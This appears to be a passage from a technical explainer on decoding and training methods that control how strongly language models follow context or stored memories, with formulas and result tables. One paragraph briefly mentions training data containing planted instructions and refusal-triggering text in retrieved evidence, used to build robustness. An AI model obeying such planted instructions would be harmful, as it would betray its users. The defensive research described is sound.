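Shi, Han and colleagues used only positive weights, 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions on which the document contradicted the model. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on Longpre and colleagues' name-swapped passages, where the false name counts as the correct answer. The gain therefore shows that the method strengthens the influence of context, not that it makes answers more truthful. Accuracy with the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%, but later tests on newer models mostly found losses with unaltered passages.

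### Turning the weight down

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to facts about the user and allowed negative weights. Llama 2 7B was given the statement "I enjoy comedy movies" and asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, a science fiction film. At a weight of −1, the answer simply described the film. At 0, it added that a comedy fan might not find the film very funny, and at higher weights it brought up possible dark humor in the script. Fifteen people rated how personal answers like these were without knowing the weights, and their ratings rose with the weight (a correlation of 0.67).

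The useful weights for weakening an anchor are between −1 and 0. In the earlier example of ten equally likely novels, a note that raises one novel's logit by 1.5 takes it from 10% to 33%. An α of −0.5 halves the boost, which lowers the novel to 19%. The preference still counts, but about four in five suggestions are other books.

When the weight is below −1, the formula penalizes whatever the context favors instead of ignoring the context. When the context was a user's D− in elementary school science and the weight was −3, the model described Newton's second law as the "law of torque" and explained rotation. This is only one example, but it is a reason not to set the weight below −1.

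The formula weakens good and bad influences alike. A setting that halves the effect of a favorite novel also halves the effect of a nut allergy on a list of snacks.

### Why one weight can't suit every passage

In the World Cup example, a positive α is right because the passage is true. If the passage instead claimed that the capital of France is London, a negative α would be right, even if all four logits were the same as before, with "Paris" in place of "Argentina" and "London" in place of "Spain".

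Jiang, Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing each model on questions where its own answer was wrong and the passage was right, and on questions where the reverse was true. The table shows how often the model's final answer exactly matched the correct one.

| Model and passage | α = −1 | α = −0.25 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, passage right | 2% | 71% | 59.5% | 21.8% |
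| Llama3-8B, passage wrong | 92% | 18% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, passage right | 0% | 66% | 91.3% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B, passage wrong | 72% | 16% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage right | 0% | 73% | 89.5% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage wrong | 74% | 4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Removing a quarter of the context's influence lowered Mistral's score by 25 points when the passage was correct and raised it by only 11 when the passage was wrong. Llama3-8B scored higher at a setting of −0.25 than at 0, even with correct passages. This is probably because exact-match scoring rejects answers with extra words, and Llama3-8B tends to keep copying from the passage after giving the answer.

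At α = 1, accuracy fell even when the passage was right. Llama3-8B copied a long sentence about Sudan when asked which country has the most pyramids, instead of stopping at the name. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early, answering "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming", and Mistral-7B sometimes produced strings of underscores. The formula multiplies a model's small tendency to continue or stop into a large one.

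Strengthening the context can also cause an error when the model and the passage agree on the right answer. Suppose the right answer scores 5 both with and without the passage, and another name in the passage scores 3 with it and 0 without. Ordinary decoding favors the right answer by 2. At α = 1, the right answer scores 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 and the other name scores 2 × 3 − 0 = 6, so decoding now favors the wrong name. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives a real example. Asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered Rashida Jones, but with context-aware decoding it gave the character's name, Zooey Rice.

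### Weights that follow the disagreement

One remedy is to calculate a new weight at every step. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, set α to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities with context ($p$) and without it ($q$):

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the World Cup example it is about 0.41, which gives Spain a probability of 93%.

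This prevents most of the damage when there is no conflict. Wang and colleagues tested Llama3-70B on 500 questions with passages that contradicted its own answers and 500 with passages rewritten to agree with them. Again, an answer counts as correct if it matches the passage.

| Method | Passage contradicts the model | Passage agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
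| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

Across four models and six question sets, AdaCAD scored 14.2 points higher than context-aware decoding and 2.4 points higher than ordinary decoding. Most of the 14.2-point gap comes from giving context-aware decoding a fixed weight of α = 1 throughout. When Wang and colleagues tuned that weight separately for each of five question sets on Llama3-8B, AdaCAD's lead over context-aware decoding shrank to 3.4 points.

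AdaCAD's weight is never negative, so the method can only strengthen the context's influence. The divergence measures how much the two runs disagree but doesn't show which is right.

The same limit applies to a method with a name that suggests more balance. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict a conflict from the model's attention. If it predicts none, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the software uses the context-aware formula with this weight:

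$$\alpha_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda \hat{s}}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is a score between 0 and 1 based on how attention divides between the context and the model's own output. With the paper's settings of α = λ = 1, the weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.

On ConflictKG, a set of 4,466 questions that Zhou and colleagues built from Wikidata, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 74.8% when the passage contradicted the model, with the passage's answer counted as correct. When there was no conflict, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.3%. This second gain must come from conflict-free questions that the classifier failed to send to ordinary decoding, because a perfect classifier would have sent them all there and left accuracy at 78.1%. Zhou and colleagues instead credit the gain to sending conflict-free questions to ordinary decoding.

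Lee and colleagues split the contrast in two. One comparison run replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and another replaces the passage with one from a different question. The score is

$$s = \ell + \gamma_D(\ell - \ell_D) + \gamma_E(\ell - \ell_E)$$

where $\ell$ is a token's log-probability with the full prompt, $\ell_D$ its value with the opposite instruction and $\ell_E$ its value with the other passage. Swapping the passage, instead of deleting it, keeps the prompt's format and roughly its length, which avoids some of the side effects of deletion.

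Changing the passage lowered the probability of the model's answers far more than changing the instruction did, with a median ratio of 22 across six models. This is consistent with how poorly instructions to ignore context have worked. The instruction mattered most when the passage contradicted the model, so Lee and colleagues gave it twice the weight of the passage. Their method raised scores by 7.2 points on false passages, where following the passage counts as correct, and by 0.8 points on true ones. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on the false passages and lost 2.1 on the true ones. Lee and colleagues tested only weights of zero and above, so nobody knows how well using separate weights for the instruction and the passage would work for weakening a passage's influence.

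### Letting confidence set the direction

Jiang, Wu and colleagues let the weight go either way. At each step, their method compares the highest probability that the model gives to any token with and without the context. If the model is more confident with the context, the software strengthens it, and if not, the software weakens it. The size of the change is again the Jensen-Shannon divergence, here called $s_t$:

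$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} +s_t & \text{if } \max_y p(y) > \max_y q(y) \\ -s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example with the false passage, the model's top answer has a probability of 73% with the passage and 95% without it. The weight is therefore −0.41, and Paris becomes the top answer at 65%. In the World Cup example, which has the same scores, Argentina also gets 65%, so the model repeats an outdated fact. The method protects confident answers, but a model can be confident and wrong, as Owusu and Feldman found with irrelevant numbers.

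The next table gives exact-match accuracy before and after the change. Natural Questions is a set of real search queries with correct passages.

| Model | Passage right, model wrong | Passage wrong, model right | Both right | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5%, 75.0% | 4.5%, 33.3% | 64.8%, 76.8% | 31.6%, 36.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3%, 88.0% | 5.3%, 22.5% | 82.8%, 82.0% | 39.3%, 36.9% |
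| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5%, 85.8% | 1.0%, 15.8% | 86.0%, 88.3% | 60.4%, 48.4% |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5%, 84.3% | 1.8%, 17.0% | 93.8%, 93.8% | 46.5%, 43.4% |

The models resisted false passages much more often than before, though they still failed to give the right answer at least two thirds of the time. Every model except Llama3-8B also became worse at using correct passages, although Jiang, Wu and colleagues write that there was no such decline. In their results, these models' scores fell by 2 to 4 points when the passage was right and the model was wrong, and by 12 points for Qwen on Natural Questions.

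Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often passages are false. Based on the two conflict columns alone, the method raises accuracy for those three models if the passage is wrong in more than about 13% to 20% of conflicts. The rate may well be lower than that for a company that searches its own checked documents, but it could be higher for a system that searches the open web or stores whatever users claim.

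The choice of direction seems to matter more than the size of the weight. When Jiang, Wu and colleagues fixed the size at 0.5 and kept the confidence rule, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 59.9% on their benchmark, compared with 54.8% for AdaCAD and 63.3% for the full method. The models in all these decoding studies are small or old by current standards, and the tests use short factual answers, so the results don't show how well negative weights would work on a long answer that draws on a dozen stored memories.

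### Training a model to follow a memory setting

Decoding methods adjust the scores a finished model produces. *Controllable Memory Usage* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead presents SteeM (Steerable Memory Agent), a system trained to rely on memory as much or as little as the user wants. For example, a researcher might want an assistant that knows every past decision about a project on one day, and a fresh opinion on the next.

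They needed a measure of reliance first. A judge model reads the question, the memories and the answer, and gives a memory-dependence score from 1 to 5:

- At 1, the answer comes from general knowledge, and memory gives at most a hint of the topic.
- At 3, memory shapes what the answer covers, but much of the reasoning is independent.
- At 5, the answer follows the project's own documents, terms and decisions so closely that it would make little sense without them.

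The alignment error is the distance between this score, $D$, and the level the user wanted, $p$:

$$\delta = |D - p|$$

Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly scored 4 or 5 for reliance, and their scores barely changed when the prompt asked for high instead of low reliance. Good training examples of low reliance were hard to collect because models rarely produced them on request.

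Huang, Tian and colleagues solved this by changing the question to fit the answer:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented long research and tutoring projects, with summaries of past sessions to serve as memories.
2. It rewrote each question to hint at a level of reliance, and Qwen3 models wrote four answers.
3. The judge scored how much each answer really relied on memory.
4. Gemini rewrote the original question again, so that it now asked for the level the answer had.

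After discarding weak answers, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the matched pairs. They then ran a round of reinforcement learning with a reward that added $-\delta$ to two quality scores. Users of the finished model say in ordinary language how much it should rely on context, for instance by asking for new ideas that don't lean on earlier drafts. A version that used five fixed tags followed the setting slightly better but did noticeably worse on a general helpfulness test.

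| Method | Average error, Qwen3-4B | Average error, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Request in the question only | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Level described in the prompt | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| SteeM, fine-tuning only | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| SteeM, with reinforcement learning | 1.19 | 1.13 |

These errors are still large. If the test requests are spread evenly over the five levels, a model that always answered at level 3 would have an average error of 1.2, about the same as SteeM. The spread of scores is therefore better evidence of control than the average, which is weak evidence alone. SteeM's answers moved toward the requested level, while the untrained model's stayed near 4 and 5. In a small study, people compared two answers written for different levels and agreed with the intended order 77% of the time for SteeM and 65% of the time for the detailed prompt. This human check matters because the training rewarded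 the model for scoring well on the judge's rubric.

Answer quality stayed about the same according to a separate scoring model. Huang, Tian and colleagues also compared SteeM with masking, in which Gemini removed some of the memories to suit the request. A judge preferred SteeM in 58.6% of comparisons for the smaller model but only 51.7% for the larger one, where masking worked nearly as well.

SteeM depends on the user knowing that memory is a problem, as when they want a fresh view of a project. A user who wrongly believes that smoking habits are the same across diets has no reason to request low reliance on that belief. The dependence score also doesn't measure whether a memory is true.

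### Training against misleading context

Training a model on bad context can also teach it to resist that context, but it may learn to resist good context too. Ori Yoran and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1,000 training questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages could make a model robust to the irrelevant ones while it kept using the relevant ones. Fine-tuning was less effective against number anchors, and did not change the share of two-step questions in SynAnchors that showed anchoring.

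*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) sets up a stricter test. Models receive step-by-step plans for a task, and every plan in training is plausible but misleading. Supervised training teaches the model to act successfully in spite of the plan, and reinforcement learning then rewards any behavior that completes the task. Useful plans appear only in the final test, which compares success rates with a good plan ($S_G$), a bad plan ($S_B$) and no plan ($S_0$):

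$$\text{utilization} = S_G - S_0, \qquad \text{robustness} = S_B - S_0$$

Suppose a model completes 50% of tasks with no plan, 70% with a good plan and 30% with a bad one. Its utilization is 20 points and its robustness is −20 points. If training taught it to ignore all plans, both would be 0. Reporting only robustness would then show a 20-point improvement and leave out the lost benefit of good plans.

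Context that mixes good and bad evidence is closer to what a search tool returns. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval Results* (2026) describes 1,300 training questions in which sound evidence appears beside wrong summaries, outdated facts, text meant to trigger a refusal, and planted instructions. The reward favors answers that use the sound evidence and ignore the rest. A later audit found that the software had sometimes replaced the trusted evidence with a sentence that didn't support the answer, but the training data were left unchanged. Such examples could teach a model to answer from its own knowledge when it should use the passage.

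### Who can use these methods

All of these methods need more access than a prompt does.

| Method | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding, AdaCAD, confidence rule | Token scores with and without context | A second run for every answer |
| Separate weights for instruction and passage | Token scores for three prompts | 3.1 times the generation time |
| Attention-based classifier | Token scores and attention weights | A trained classifier, and a second run for predicted conflicts |
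| Switching off entrainment heads | Control over the network's parts | A search for the heads in each model |
| SteeM and other training | The model's parameters | Training data and computing, but no second run |

Zhou and colleagues timed several methods on the same questions. Context-aware decoding took 0.50 seconds per question, AdaCAD 0.52 and their own method 0.96, so calculating a new weight at each step, as AdaCAD does, adds little time beyond that of the second run.

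Users of closed models usually lack this access. Wang and colleagues and Jiang, Wu and colleagues note that their methods don't work with services that return only text. Context Steering can work with a service that returns log-probabilities, but if the service returns only a few top tokens, a token may appear in the list for one run and be missing from the other. Both runs also have to continue from the same chosen token. Unless the service handles this itself, a 200-token answer takes 400 requests.

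A developer with text-only access can get a cruder effect by leaving the memories out of a random half of requests. In the World Cup example, Spain would come up 39% of the time, the average of 5% without the passage and 73% with it. This could restore variety to book or music suggestions at no extra cost. It is a poor fix for a false memory, which would still fully affect half of the answers.
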